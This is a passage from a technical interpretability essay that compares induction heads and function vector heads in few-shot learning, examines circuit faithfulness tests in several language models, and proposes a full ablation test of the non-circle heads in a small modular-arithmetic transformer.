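To separate the two kinds of head, Yin and Steinhardt used ablation with exclusion. When they removed heads by induction score, they skipped any head in the top 2% by function vector score, and vice versa. Pythia 6.9B has 1,024 heads, so about 20 are skipped each time. Removing 5% by induction score then means removing the 51 highest-scoring heads that are not among those 20.

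In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads while protecting the top function vector heads reduced few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function vector heads while protecting the top induction heads still greatly reduced accuracy, and the gap between the two effects grew with model size. The results also held when the removed heads' outputs were replaced with zeros or other heads' outputs instead of averages. The paper shows the accuracies only on graphs.

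Explaining few-shot learning by induction left the function vector heads unexplained, even though the model's few-shot learning depended more on them than on most of the induction heads.

In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026), Kapl, Maile and colleagues repeated the test on three models of about 3 billion parameters that they had trained on the same text. The first was an ordinary 36-layer transformer, the second grew from four layers to 36 during training by duplicating blocks of layers, and the third ran one block of layers twice. In all three, removing function vector heads reduced few-shot performance more than removing induction heads did.

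However, the size of the gap depended on how the model was built. When Kapl and colleagues removed larger shares of the induction heads, the grown and looped models lost more few-shot performance than the ordinary one, so a model's size alone doesn't determine how much it relies on induction. In the grown model, ten of the twelve strongest induction heads were descended from just two heads of the original four-layer network.

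### Three reasons for the disagreement

Yin and Steinhardt give three reasons why earlier work favoured induction heads, and they consider the choice of metric the most important. Olsson and colleagues had measured in-context learning by loss. When Yin and Steinhardt measured the token-loss difference, the order reversed, and in models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced the difference more than removing function vector heads did. This gap narrowed as models grew. In the smallest models, neither kind mattered noticeably more than random heads.

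Kapl and colleagues found the same reversal in all three of their models. They also measured how much the loss rose at each position in the text. After the first few tokens, removing function vector heads raised the loss by a roughly constant amount, while removing induction heads raised it by more at later positions.

Removing heads changes the token-loss difference only if it changes the loss by different amounts at the early and late tokens. Suppose removing one set of heads raises the loss by 0.3 nats at both the 50th and the 500th token, while removing another raises it by 0 at the 50th and 0.2 at the 500th. Removing the first set does more harm at both positions, but only removing the second reduces the token-loss difference. Something similar happened in the ordinary 3-billion-parameter model. Function vector heads mattered more than induction heads even for predicting late tokens,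 but removing the induction heads reduced the token-loss difference more. In the grown and looped models, induction heads eventually became more important than function vector heads for late tokens. A large effect on token-loss difference therefore shows that a head becomes more useful as the context grows, but not that it is the most useful head late in the context.

The second reason is that the two scores are correlated. Earlier experimenters who removed induction heads also removed some heads that carried function vectors, and may have credited induction with those heads' effect. The third is that much of the detailed work on induction used small models. In the smallest model that Yin and Steinhardt tested, which had 70 million parameters, the two kinds of head had similar effects on few-shot accuracy.

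These reasons explain the results of Olsson and colleagues better than those of Crosbie and Shutova, who measured few-shot accuracy in models of 8 and 20 billion parameters. Only the overlap between induction heads and function vector heads could explain Crosbie and Shutova's result. But they removed as few as 1% of heads, and Yin and Steinhardt found little overlap at that percentage in their own models. Differences between the tasks may explain the rest of the disagreement. A model that has recognised the antonym task can find "cold" from "hot" using what it learned in training, but it can only get the label "Foo" from the prompt. Heads that retrieve tokens from the prompt should therefore matter more when the labels are arbitrary. Running ablation with exclusion on the letter-string tasks in Llama-3-8B would test this explanation.

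### Limits of the comparison

Exclusion only partly separates the two groups, because it protects just the top 2% of induction heads. The function vector heads removed in the test can still rank above 90% of all heads on induction. Yin and Steinhardt sometimes describe these heads as having low induction scores, but the scores are low only compared with the very highest. The experiment shows that the model needs heads outside the usual induction set, but some of these may still use induction as part of what they do. Yin and Steinhardt think this is unlikely, because removing function vector heads without significant induction scores still did substantial harm.

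The selection also favours function vector heads. They are chosen for raising the probability of the right answer on few-shot prompts, so their larger effect on few-shot answers is not very surprising. Induction heads are chosen for where they attend in random text. Exclusion adds to the imbalance because it leaves out the induction heads with the largest measured effect on few-shot answers and tests only the others. Using different tasks for selection and testing does not remove the function vector heads' advantage. The evidence that function vector heads matter is therefore stronger than the evidence that induction heads don't.

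The list of function vector heads also depends on the selection method. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) compares two rankings of such heads in Gemma-2-2B that agree on only five or six of the top ten. Ranking heads by the raw size of their outputs selected some whose outputs were large for reasons unrelated to the task, and these heads were useless as function vectors.

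Function vector heads don't do the task alone either. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) describes a test in the same model, using sequences that follow an "ABA" pattern. Without examples, the model continued the pattern correctly 1% of the time. Adding a function vector, built from the outputs of 29 heads, raised this to 86%, while random vectors of the same length left it at 0.5%. With the function vector still added, zeroing nine retrieval heads at the last position reduced accuracy to 13%. The vector still specified the rule, but the model could no longer retrieve the token the rule required.

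Some heads that respond to the task make the model worse at it. Han-yu Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, gave three Pythia models prompts with four pairs of digits, each labelled A or B by a hidden rule such as "A if the sum is more than 7". Wang selected heads whose output depended on the example labels, then divided them into "writers", which support the right label, and "cancellers", which oppose it. On 500 new prompts for each combination of model and rule family, zeroing the writers lowered the right label's margin over the wrong one by 0.25 to 0.99 nats, while zeroing the cancellers raised it by 0.13 to 0.29 nats and raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points.

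In the smallest model, on one family of rules, removing the writers lowered the margin by 0.25, removing the cancellers raised it by 0.29, and removing both left it almost unchanged. This matches the constructed example in which a helper and an opponent hide each other's effects, but in a real model. However, the model was poor at the task, with an accuracy of 54.6% that rose to 61.4% without the cancellers. Wang also chose the candidate heads by their sensitivity to labels rather than by their function vector score, so they may not be the heads that Yin and Steinhardt removed. The roles also changed with the task, since one group of cancellers helped the model when it had to give antonyms.

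### Copying without the clearest induction heads

The heads with the clearest induction pattern may not be the ones that matter most, even for copying repeated text, where the induction account should be strongest. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* extends its test on repeated random tokens, which measures copying rather than few-shot learning, from GPT-2 small to five more models. In each model, one group of heads with strongly connected weights contains at least three of the five clearest induction heads. The table gives the percentage of the model's improvement on a repeated block that disappeared when the five heads, the rest of the group or the whole group were fixed at their mean outputs. The last column gives the median for five random sets of heads from outside the group, each as large as the group.

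| Model | Heads in group | Five induction heads | Rest of group | Whole group | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 30 | 60.8 | 72.9 | 94.7 | 2.4 |
| GPT-2 medium | 47 | 4.7 | 75.4 | 93.4 | 2.0 |
| GPT-2 large | 184 | 3.6 | 102.0 | 108.5 | 23.9 |
| GPT-Neo 125M | 32 | 63.7 | 100.5 | 101.3 | 63.5 |
| Pythia 160M | 25 | 60.0 | 92.1 | 86.2 | 6.9 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 443 | 41.3 | 96.9 | 97.1 | 2.9 |

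In every model, removing the rest of the group did more harm than removing the five induction heads. The contrast is clearest in GPT-2 medium, which copied almost as well as before without its five clearest induction heads but lost three-quarters of its improvement without the other 42. (The rest of the group is also a much larger set, and the GPT-Neo result means little, because removing random heads did nearly as much damage there as removing the five. Values above 100 mean that the model predicted the repeat worse than the first block.)

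In GPT-2 small, removing the main previous-token head, 4.11, reduced the improvement by only 1.9%, and removing the group's other 24 heads outside the five induction heads reduced it by 13.5%. Removing all 25 reduced it by 72.9%, far more than the sum, so some of the 24 can probably compensate when the previous-token head is missing. The reductions from removing the five induction heads alone and these 25 heads alone add up to much more than the reduction from removing the whole group. This would be expected if the 25 supplied information to the induction heads, because removing either set would stop the copying.

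But the rest of the group may well include weaker induction heads, such as the sixth- or tenth-strongest in a model with hundreds of heads, because the cut-off of five is arbitrary. The rest of the group is therefore not the same as the heads that induction leaves unexplained. The result for GPT-2 medium shows that other heads can replace the five clearest induction heads, but those other heads could be induction heads too.

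## Running a language model on its explained heads alone

Yin and Steinhardt removed heads with a known role. The converse test keeps the explained heads and replaces all the others, which measures f(E) directly. Andrew Gao and William Gao ran this test in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, mainly on Qwen3-4B, a language model with 1,152 heads. They had first worked out how the model classifies sentences from examples.

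### How the model looks up a label

Each line of their prompts contains a sentence, an arrow and an arbitrary label, as in "The soup was cold and the waiter rude -> bar". Complaints might be labeled "bar" and compliments "foo". The last line stops at the arrow, and the score is the margin of the right label over the other. Gao and Gao report separate results for symbols such as "foo" and rare words such as "zorp".

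In their account, each label token works as a memory slot. The residual stream at that token holds the label and the class of the preceding sentence. About twenty heads in the middle layers copy the class there from the sentence. At the final arrow, about ninety "reader" heads in the upper layers attend to the slots whose stored class matches the new sentence's class and copy their labels. A reader is therefore a kind of induction head that matches classes instead of tokens.

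The readers copy labels only when there is a signal at the final arrow. Without it, they attend mostly to the first token. Sixteen heads in the early layers detect repeated labels, which leads to this signal. About two dozen "brake" heads write against the most recent label, which offsets the readers' bias towards recent examples. Removing 24 brakes raised the margin by 1.39 nats, nearly tripling it, while removing 24 random heads from the same layers raised it by 0.22. Removing twenty readers lowered the margin by 0.74 nats, though removing any one reader lowered it by at most 0.09.

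To see how much information passes through the readers, Gao and Gao replaced the sentence in one example with a sentence of the other class and kept its label. The margin fell by 1.80 nats with rare words and 0.95 with symbols. They then ran the original prompt, replacing only the outputs of twenty readers at the final arrow with those from the changed prompt. The margin fell by 1.08 and 0.54 nats, or 60% and 57% of the full effect. But these outputs also depend on earlier heads, some of which may be unnamed.

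### Replacing the other thousand heads

In the direct test, Gao and Gao kept the late MLPs and 67 heads with named roles, and replaced the output of every other head at the final arrow. They changed nothing at earlier positions.

The test was uninformative when the reference value was each head's mean output over ordinary text. The named heads scored −0.79 nats with rare words and −0.88 with symbols, while random sets of the same size scored −0.83 and −0.79, and keeping no heads gave −0.82 and −0.81. (The text presents these as final margins. They may be changes from the intact model, but the comparison comes out the same.) The ordinary-text means were 2.5 times as far from the heads' real outputs as means over the test prompts were, so they probably put the residual stream into a state that later layers could not use. Without the random sets for comparison, the named heads' low scores would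 have looked like evidence against the circuit.

The reference that worked was a mean over test prompts with the same two labels, or the head's output on one other such prompt. Matching the labels turned out to be essential. The dataset lists every prompt twice in a row, once with each pair of labels, and in an early version Gao and Gao took the replacement outputs from the next prompt in the list. That prompt often had the same sentences, so the replaced heads still carried the right class. A set of 79 heads, made up of the original 67 and 12 that later screens had added, appeared to beat the intact model by 0.49 nats on symbols. With a properly matched partner, it scored 0.28 nats below the intact model. The correction of 0.77 nats is larger than the whole intact margin of 0.55. (An appendix also gives results for a "91-head set", including a similar gain of 0.46 on symbols. The number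 doesn't fit the other head counts, and the gain looks like another product of the old reference.)

The matched reference is also more lenient than the one Wang and colleagues used. Theirs came from sentences that never repeat a name, while every prompt in Gao and Gao's test repeats its labels. Gao and Gao's replacements therefore preserve whatever the unnamed heads contribute in response to repetition, which is the information that opens the gate.

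Even a reasonable reference can make the wrong circuit look better, because it changes the inputs that the kept heads receive. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared circuits of equal size from four automatic search methods, using resampled outputs. In 13% to 24% of pairs, the circuit with output probabilities closer to those of the full model matched the model's answers less often on new prompts. Some disagreement between these two measures is unsurprising, but restoring some of the original signals reversed the ranking in 96 of 100 selected cases. Small differences between head sets are therefore weak evidence, though the gap between named and random heads in Qwen3-4B is not small.

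### From 79 heads to 189

Gao and Gao state that the 79 heads keep about 60% of the margin with both kinds of label. With resampled outputs, their figures are 59% for rare words (0.67 of 1.14 nats) but only 49% for symbols (0.27 of 0.55 nats). The 95% interval for symbols runs from 9% to 84%. With mean outputs, the shares are 77% for rare words and 60% for symbols.

The table shows how the margin changed, in nats, when they replaced all the unnamed heads or only those in one band of layers.

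| Heads replaced at the final arrow | 79 kept: symbols | 79 kept: rare words | 189 kept: symbols | 189 kept: rare words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All unnamed heads | −0.28 | −0.47 | +0.89 | +1.26 |
| Unnamed heads in layers 0–19 | −0.16 | −0.29 | −0.07 | −0.17 |
| Unnamed heads in layers 20–27 | −0.07 | −0.10 | +0.40 | +0.99 |
| Unnamed heads in layers 28–35 | +0.09 | +0.17 | +0.35 | +0.65 |
| All except a random set of similar size | −0.65 | −0.98 | −0.64 | −0.98 |

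With 79 heads kept, the largest loss came from the first twenty layers, which compute the class of the new sentence. Adding the four heads that stood out in the screen of these layers hardly reduced the loss. Gao and Gao attribute the loss to hundreds of heads that each contribute a few thousandths of a nat, and they treat these layers as the circuit's input rather than part of it. The gains in the last eight layers come from the opposing heads mentioned at the start.

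The larger set came from a study of labels with meanings, such as "animal" and "food". Gao and Gao ran each prompt with the natural labels and again with the labels swapped. Half the sum of the two margins measures the effect of the examples, and half the difference measures the effect of the labels' meanings. In the intact model, these effects were 2.87 and 2.52 nats. With only the heads named so far, the model kept only about a quarter of the examples' effect, so Gao and Gao screened the upper layers again, one head at a time, and added 110 heads. They had predicted that at most ten heads in the last eight layers would pass the threshold, but 37 did.

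With 189 heads kept and resampled outputs for the rest, the part that follows the examples was 0.16 nats below the intact model's, well within the error. On symbols and rare words, however, the circuit's margins were now larger than the model's, at about 1.44 nats compared with 0.55 on symbols and 2.40 compared with 1.14 on rare words. Although the added heads barely matter on symbol prompts when removed one at a time, together they raised the circuit's margin by 1.17 nats on symbols and 1.73 on rare words.

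### Why beating the model is a mismatch

Gao and Gao conclude that the circuit is complete within the layers where the mechanism operates. Whether the higher margin supports this depends on what the score is for. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, point out that researchers use "faithfulness" for two different goals. One is to find the components that help the model perform a task, and the other is to find every component that affects performance, for better or worse. They define

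faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where m is the logit difference for the circuit C, the full model M, or the model with everything ablated, ∅. For the first goal, higher is better. For the second, the best score is 1, and 1.5 is as bad as 0.5. (The benchmark averages over circuits of many sizes, but the same distinction applies to a single circuit.)

For the margins in Qwen3-4B, this formula gives the 79 heads 0.59 on symbols and 0.51 on rare words, where "everything ablated" means keeping no heads at the final arrow. The 189 heads score about 2.3 on both. By definition, the intact model scores 1 and keeping no heads scores 0, so the 189 heads are further from the intact model than either the 79 heads or no heads at all. The second goal is the relevant one for explaining how the model works, so the larger circuit is worse by this standard.

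Other circuits have also scored higher than the full model. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a score of 3.48 for a circuit that handles one type of sentence readers tend to misread at first, and 0.20 for a circuit that handles another. According to *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024), scores can exceed 1 because some of a model's heads promote the answer and others suppress it. The screens in Qwen3-4B searched mainly for heads whose removal lowered the margin. A circuit that includes these heads but omits the ones that suppress the answer will tend to score higher than the full model.

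The opposing heads can matter for in-context learning. When Gao and Gao kept the 189 heads and replaced the rest with their mean outputs, the part of the margin that follows the examples rose by 0.97 nats, but the part that follows word meanings rose by 2.8. With swapped labels, the second part counts against the right answer. By these figures, the average margin on swapped labels fell from +0.35 nats to about −1.5. On such prompts, the intact model slightly favours the examples, but the 189 heads alone would usually follow the meanings of the labels.

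The sorting is also partly circular, since Gao and Gao added heads because those heads mattered. This affects the results on symbols and rare words less, because most of the added heads were found by screening on other prompts.

The test also doesn't cover how the model builds its slots. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) lists the choice of token positions among the decisions that define a faithfulness test. This test replaced heads only at the final arrow, so all 1,152 could still write to the label tokens. Two results suggest that unnamed heads help there. Removing six of the named heads that write classes into the slots did no more damage than removing six random heads from the same layers. Removing the sixteen repeat detectors eliminated only about half of the difference in the gate signal between prompts with and without repeated labels, and Gao and Gao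 don't know where the other half comes from. Replacing the unnamed heads at every position might therefore give a much lower score.

Gao and Gao report neither the original completeness test, which removes the same subsets of heads from the circuit and the model, nor the conditional test for backups. They do report the extreme case of removing all 189 explained heads at the final arrow, in a version of Qwen3-4B trained to follow instructions. This lowered the margin by 0.61 nats on symbols and 1.00 on rare words, almost exactly as much as removing every head (0.60 and 1.00). The unexplained heads therefore can't read out the answer by themselves, but they could still compensate when only some of the explained heads are missing.

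### SmolLM3 and Llama

Gao and Gao repeated the test in SmolLM3-3B, which has 576 heads, and Llama-3.2-3B, which has 672. They named each model's heads separately, then used the same kinds of screen to add heads to each set. The table gives the change in margin, in nats, relative to the intact model, with resampled outputs.

| Model | Heads kept | Symbols | Rare words |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 107 | +0.62 | +0.59 |
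| SmolLM3-3B | 122 | +0.87 | +1.01 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 111 | +0.09 | +0.68 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 163 | +0.03 | +0.75 |

Random sets of the same size as the final ones lowered the margin by 0.71 and 1.11 nats in SmolLM3 and by 0.26 and 0.71 in Llama, so in both models the named heads are a far better choice than random heads. Llama on symbols is the only case in the table where the circuit nearly matches the full model. In SmolLM3, replacing the unnamed heads of layers 18 to 29 raised the margin by 1.45 nats on symbols and 2.20 on rare words, which means that many of the heads outside that circuit also lower the margin.

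The direction of the mismatch depends on the prompts. When the classes had a clear meaning, such as animals and food, but the labels were arbitrary, the sets of explained heads that Gao and Gao had at that stage fell short of the intact model by 0.82 and 0.47 nats in SmolLM3 and by 0.58 and 0.11 nats in Llama. All these tests use two classes, short sentences and at most twelve examples. Gao and Gao limit their account to that setting.

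### A circuit that falls short

Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, studied prompts with a false rule, such as "1+1=3, 2+2=5, 3+3=". The model has to infer that it should add one to every sum and answer 7. In Gemma-2 9B, which also has 672 heads, they found a circuit of 18:

- Eight previous-token heads act at the answers in the examples, where they seem to register that the answer isn't the expected one.
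- Six "function induction" heads attend from the final equals sign to those answers and write the instruction to add one.
- Four "consolidation" heads in the last two layers seem to weigh the ordinary sum against the shifted one.

Each function induction head writes a different part of the rule. For example, one promotes the number above the ordinary sum, and another promotes all larger digits. When Ye and colleagues replaced the outputs of all six heads with outputs from ordinary addition prompts, the model gave the ordinary sum every time. Accuracy on the shifted task fell from 86% to 0%, so any backups did not make up for the loss. Replacing the outputs with zeros or means had the same effect, while replacing those of six random heads made little difference.

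To test the circuit alone, they measured F, the logit of the ordinary sum minus the logit of the shifted one. The full model scored 7.17 on ordinary prompts and −1.26 on shifted ones. On shifted prompts, the circuit scored 0.56, which gives

faithfulness = (7.17 − 0.56) / (7.17 + 1.26) = 78.4%

Yet F is positive for the circuit and negative for the full model. On average, the circuit alone still scores 6 above 7, so it recovers most of the distance between the two tasks without reaching the right answer. Accuracy, in turn, can stay the same even when the right answer's margin over the others shrinks. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) reports that 72 heads of Llama-7B kept all of the model's accuracy at tracking objects in a text, which doesn't rule out a much smaller margin.

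Ye and colleagues also removed various sets of heads from both the circuit and the full model, a comparison that is missing for Qwen3-4B. The two scores rose and fell together, but the full model usually stayed slightly closer to the shifted answer, so some heads outside the circuit were still contributing. Ye and colleagues call the circuit "partially complete".

To find the missing heads, the researchers added each head outside the circuit to it, one at a time. Seven changed faithfulness by more than 1.5 percentage points. Four of these look like function induction heads and one like a consolidation head, so the explanation had identified the right types of head but missed some heads of those types. The other two fit no group. One attends to earlier equals signs, and the other probably weakens the ordinary answer.

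Six of the seven heads raised faithfulness, and adding those six brought it to 89%. The seventh lowered it, and with all seven it was 82%. The 89% circuit is closer to the model's behaviour, but it leaves out a head that has a measurable effect and resembles the function induction heads. The original 18 already include heads that work against the answer. When Ye and colleagues added the outputs of the four consolidation heads to a simpler prompt, together they promoted the ordinary answer and suppressed the shifted one. With the six helpful heads added, 11% of the effect is still missing, and no other head raises faithfulness by more than 1.5 points when added by itself to the original circuit.

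## Worked test: the non-circle heads of a modular arithmetic model

He et al. found circular patterns in a two-layer model with eight heads. They believed that the heads without circles don't matter to this model, but they report no ablation to support this. An experimenter could test every combination of the eight heads in minutes, whereas models like Qwen3-4B and Gemma-2 9B have so many heads that researchers can test only a tiny fraction of the combinations.

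### The task and two ways to solve it

Every prompt follows a rule of the form

z = ax + by mod 29

where "mod 29" means the remainder after division by 29. The prompt lists up to 32 triples (x, y, z) with the same a and b, and the model has to predict each z using the triples before it. It never sees the pair (a, b), which is called the task vector. There are 29 × 29 = 841 task vectors. He and colleagues trained models on some of them and kept the others for testing, and they divided the input pairs (x, y) in the same way. The hardest prompts combine an unseen task vector with unseen inputs.

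Models needed at least two layers to solve unseen tasks. The two-layer model has four heads per layer and an MLP after each set of heads. Larger models go through a stage where they can handle new inputs for familiar task vectors but not new task vectors. The two-layer model skips this stage and goes straight from memorising its training data to solving unseen tasks. Its accuracy on the training data drops sharply when it does.

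The models seem to use two algorithms, one of which is ratio matching. Suppose that a = b = 6 and the prompt contains the pair (2, 3), for which 12 + 18 = 30, or 1 mod 29. If the model then has to answer for (4, 6), it can double the earlier answer to get 2, because (4, 6) is twice (2, 3). The rule gives the same result, since 24 + 36 = 60, or 2 mod 29.

If the prompt contains only (1, 2), with answer 18, and (1, 1), with answer 12, ratio matching fails because (4, 6) is a multiple of neither. But adding the two pairs and doubling the sum gives (4, 6), so the answer is 2 × (18 + 12) = 60, again 2 mod 29. In general, the model has to find numbers c₁ and c₂ such that

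c₁(x₁, y₁) + c₂(x₂, y₂) = (x, y) mod 29

and then answer c₁z₁ + c₂z₂ mod 29. This is modular regression. Neither algorithm involves working out a and b. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Paper club He et al on modular arithmetic part I*, likewise interprets the models as learning heuristics that work across tasks, not a general way of inferring the hidden numbers.

The two algorithms can solve different prompts. The 840 pairs other than (0, 0) fall into 30 families of 28, each consisting of the multiples of one pair. Ratio matching needs an earlier example from the same family as the final pair. A random example is in that family with probability 1/30, so the chance of at least one match among 31 random examples is 1 − (29/30)³¹, or about 65%. Ratio matching can't solve the other 35% of prompts, while modular regression needs only two examples from different families. The two-layer model relies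 mainly on ratio matching and is poor at combining examples. The four-layer model shifts from ratio matching to modular regression as the number of examples grows.

### Circles inside circles

Multiplication mod 29 has a circular structure. Every number from 1 to 28 is a power of 27 mod 29, and its logarithm is the exponent. Multiplying two numbers adds their logarithms mod 28. With the numbers arranged around a circle in order of their logarithms, doubling moves each one 15 places. For example, 2 and 3 have logarithms 15 and 19, and their doubles, 4 and 6, have logarithms 2 and 6, 15 places further on. So if two pairs have the same ratio, the same rotation takes each number in one pair to the matching number in the other.

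To see whether heads use this structure, He and colleagues kept the earlier examples in a prompt fixed and varied the last pair over all 841 possibilities. They joined a head's outputs at x and y into one vector and plotted the vectors along their first two principal components. For one first-layer head, the points formed 28 small circles arranged around a large one. Each small circle corresponded to one nonzero value of x, and the points for x = 0 were at the centre. This head attends only to the current token and the two before it, and its pattern was the same for every task vector.

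A second-layer head had a similar pattern, but it attended to earlier triples as well as the current one, and the details depended on the task vector and the earlier examples. He et al. suggest that the first head puts numbers into a form that makes multiplication easy and that the second uses this form to compare and rescale examples. They think an MLP then combines the rescaled examples, but found no conclusive evidence for this in the MLPs.

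The first two components explain only about 40% of the variance in one of these heads' outputs and 20% in the other's. The plot therefore leaves out most of the output, even for a "circle head", and a head with no circle in its first two components could have one in its third and fourth.

Whether a head has a circle also depends on which outputs are plotted. For another first-layer head, He and colleagues plotted the outputs at x and z instead of x and y, and think the head may rescale examples for the next layer. Counting this head, the model has three circle heads and five others. He and colleagues show plots for all eight heads but give no numerical rule for telling a circle from a shapeless cloud.

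### The evidence for the belief

In their NeurIPS 2024 paper, He and colleagues say they believe that "the non-circle heads are not essential" to the model's performance, but they do not list their reasons. In the revised version of November 2024, they still leave testing this to future work. Their source code is public.

The paper's best indirect evidence comes from comparing models trained on different numbers of tasks. With fewer tasks, the attention pattern of the first circle head became patchy, its circles lost their shape, and the model stopped solving unseen tasks. This suggests that the circles are related to generalising, but it is little evidence about the other heads. The plots would look the same if the model needed both a circle head and a shapeless head, and both developed only with enough training tasks.

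Another result in the paper counts against relying on visible structure. In the two-layer model, the token embeddings form circles, with even and odd logarithms in separate groups. The four-layer model's embeddings show no such pattern in their first three principal components, yet one of its heads produces a circle of circles. The head must get its information about the numbers from those embeddings, so they carry useful structure that the plots don't show, and the non-circle heads could too.

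Comparing the size of the heads' outputs is a quick check, because He and colleagues trained the model with strong weight decay, which keeps shrinking weights unless they help reduce the training loss. A useless head should therefore end up with small weights and a small output. If the non-circle heads have outputs about as large as those of the circle heads, they probably helped during training, although they may have helped memorise training tasks rather than solve new ones. The two-layer model also seems short of capacity, so it is less likely to have left five of its eight heads unused. However, it may be short of layers or MLP neurons rather than heads.

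### What follow-up studies tested

Later studies of similar tasks have removed or patched heads, but none of those below tests the non-circle heads. Qchohi and Rossi (2026) used the task closest to the original in *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization*. They trained six-layer models on the same kind of arithmetic with four random seeds, and found that uncertainty about the models' weights dropped sharply when the models began to generalise. They did not study what individual heads do.

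The later paper *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?* (Tao, Doshi, He and colleagues, 2025) studies sequences in which each number is (ax + c) mod m, where x is the previous number. The model has to infer a, c and m from the sequence. In a four-layer model, the outputs of several first-layer heads grouped numbers by their remainder after division by 3, 4 or 14. Removing one of these heads mostly harmed predictions of the digits that depended on its remainders. When m was 2,048, a power of 2, removing the head for remainders after division by 3 did little harm and even slightly improved predictions of some digits, so a head can have a clear structure without being needed for a particular prompt.

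Another first-layer head attended to the largest numbers so far and gave the later layers an estimate of m. When Tao and colleagues replaced this head's output with its output on a sequence with m = 1,024, the model often predicted numbers below 1,024. No other head had this effect. The head "does not exhibit a strong grouping bias" in the plots that revealed the structure of the others, so a researcher who kept only the heads with visible groups would have discarded it. The model of He and colleagues always works mod 29, so it doesn't need a head that estimates m, but the same method of plotting missed a head that mattered in Tao and colleagues' model.

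*Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers* (2025), a follow-up on more complex random-number generators, zeroed every head one at a time. Some heads in the last layers mattered mainly for one type of generator, and others for another. The test did not remove several heads together, so it can't detect redundancy among them.

Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Algebra*, trained a model with 32 heads on algebra problems in which the meaning of each symbol changes from prompt to prompt. They copied each head's output from a prompt that contained the answer into one that didn't. One head raised the probability of the right answer by 0.91, and no other raised it by more than 0.08. This test denoises one head at a time, so it doesn't show that the other 31 are unnecessary. The model was also almost perfect on many problems whose answers it could not copy. On those problems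 this head often promoted no particular answer, so other parts of the model must solve them.

### A proposed test

The following design is a proposal and has no results yet. It keeps the trained weights fixed, except in the last step, and measures performance with every possible subset of heads removed. Eight heads have 2⁸ = 256 subsets, so testing each one on 10,000 prompts would take about 2.6 million runs of a very small model, probably a few minutes on one GPU.

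**The partition.** The experimenter first needs a rule for what counts as a circle. Let u and v be the logarithms of x and y. For each whole number k from 1 to 13, regress the head's outputs on the four terms

cos(2πku/28), sin(2πku/28), cos(2πkv/28), sin(2πkv/28)

and record the share of the variance that they explain. The circle score is the largest share for any k, where k is the number of times the pattern goes around before it repeats. The experimenter should also compute the score for x with z and for y with z, because the choice of positions affects which circles appear. Circles in the second layer depend on the prompt, so those scores should be averages over separate fits for many prompts.

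Shuffling the logarithms among the numbers gives the score to expect by chance. Experimenters should set the cut-off on a few models outside the test, and fix it before removing any heads. The 256 measurements don't depend on how the heads are divided, so a reader who disagrees about a borderline head can move it to the other group and look up the result.

The main test replaces each non-circle head's output with its mean at the same position, averaged over many task vectors and inputs. The position has to match because x, y and z tokens have different functions. Repeating the test with zeros and with resampled outputs would show whether the result depends on the replacement value. The heads should be ablated at all positions, with the attention patterns of the remaining heads free to change.

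In training, every task in a batch used the same inputs in the same order, because the models did not learn otherwise. If an experimenter reuses that code for resampling and takes a head's replacement output from the next prompt in the batch, that prompt may have the same x and y. In that case, the supposedly removed head will still supply them.

All test prompts should use task vectors and inputs not seen in training. If training uses 512 task vectors, 329 are left. Half of these can be used to compute the means and circle scores, and the other half to measure the effects. Prompts with the same task vector are not independent, so error estimates should treat each task vector as one observation.

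The experimenter should report both accuracy and the log-probability of the correct answer. Chance accuracy is 1/29, or 3.4%, and a model that gives every number the same probability has an average log-probability of −3.37 nats. If the damaged model's average is well below −3.37, the model is confidently wrong, which suggests that the reference values supply false information.

The results should also be split by the number of examples and by whether the final pair is a multiple of an earlier one (a match). If removing the non-circle heads had no effect on prompts with a match but lowered accuracy on the rest, the circle heads would be enough for ratio matching, and the non-circle heads would help to combine examples. An overall average could hide this difference, because most prompts with 31 examples contain a match.

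Let E be the circle heads and U the non-circle heads. The 256 results include the effect of removing each head individually and the performance of E alone and of U alone. The damage claim, that U adds nothing once circle heads are missing, is also easy to check in full, because the three circle heads have only eight subsets.

The 256 also include the matched controls. If E has two heads in the first layer and one in the second, 6 × 4 = 24 sets, including E, have the same number of heads in each layer. If E does best of all 24, the p-value from one model is 1/24, the smallest possible.

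The test needs several training runs, perhaps ten. The heads must be partitioned again for each run because head numbers don't correspond between runs. Only models that solve unseen tasks should count, and the experimenter should choose the checkpoint in advance.

The last step is to train new models with as many heads per layer as E has. Each head should stay 128 channels wide. The usual implementation splits the 512 channels evenly among the heads, so going from four heads to two would double each head's width. These models also need their own learning-rate search, since a model may fail only because it is harder to train.

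### What each outcome would show

The tolerance for "about as well" should also be set in advance, for example at 5% of the log-probability difference between the full model and the model with no heads. A model can fit more than one row of the table.

| Result | What it would show |
|---|---|
| E alone does about as well as the full model, and U makes no difference when circle heads are missing | The belief is correct for this model, even in the strict sense of the damage claim |
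| E alone does about as well, but U reduces the damage when a circle head is missing | The intact model doesn't need the non-circle heads, but they can act as backups |
| Any one non-circle head can be removed without loss, but E alone does much worse | The non-circle heads can replace one another, and the model needs some of them |
| E alone fails with zeros but does about as well with means | The model needs a constant from the non-circle heads, not what they compute from the prompt |
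| E alone fails with zeros, means, resampled outputs and fitted constants | The non-circle heads very probably supply necessary information, and the belief is wrong |
| E alone keeps its accuracy but loses log-probability | The non-circle heads add to the model's confidence in answers it would give anyway |
| E alone does better than the full model | Some non-circle heads work against the right answer, so they are dispensable but not idle |
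| U alone does about as well as the full model | The model doesn't need the circle heads either |
| E alone fails, but new models with as few heads succeed | The task doesn't require the extra heads, but the original model relies on them |

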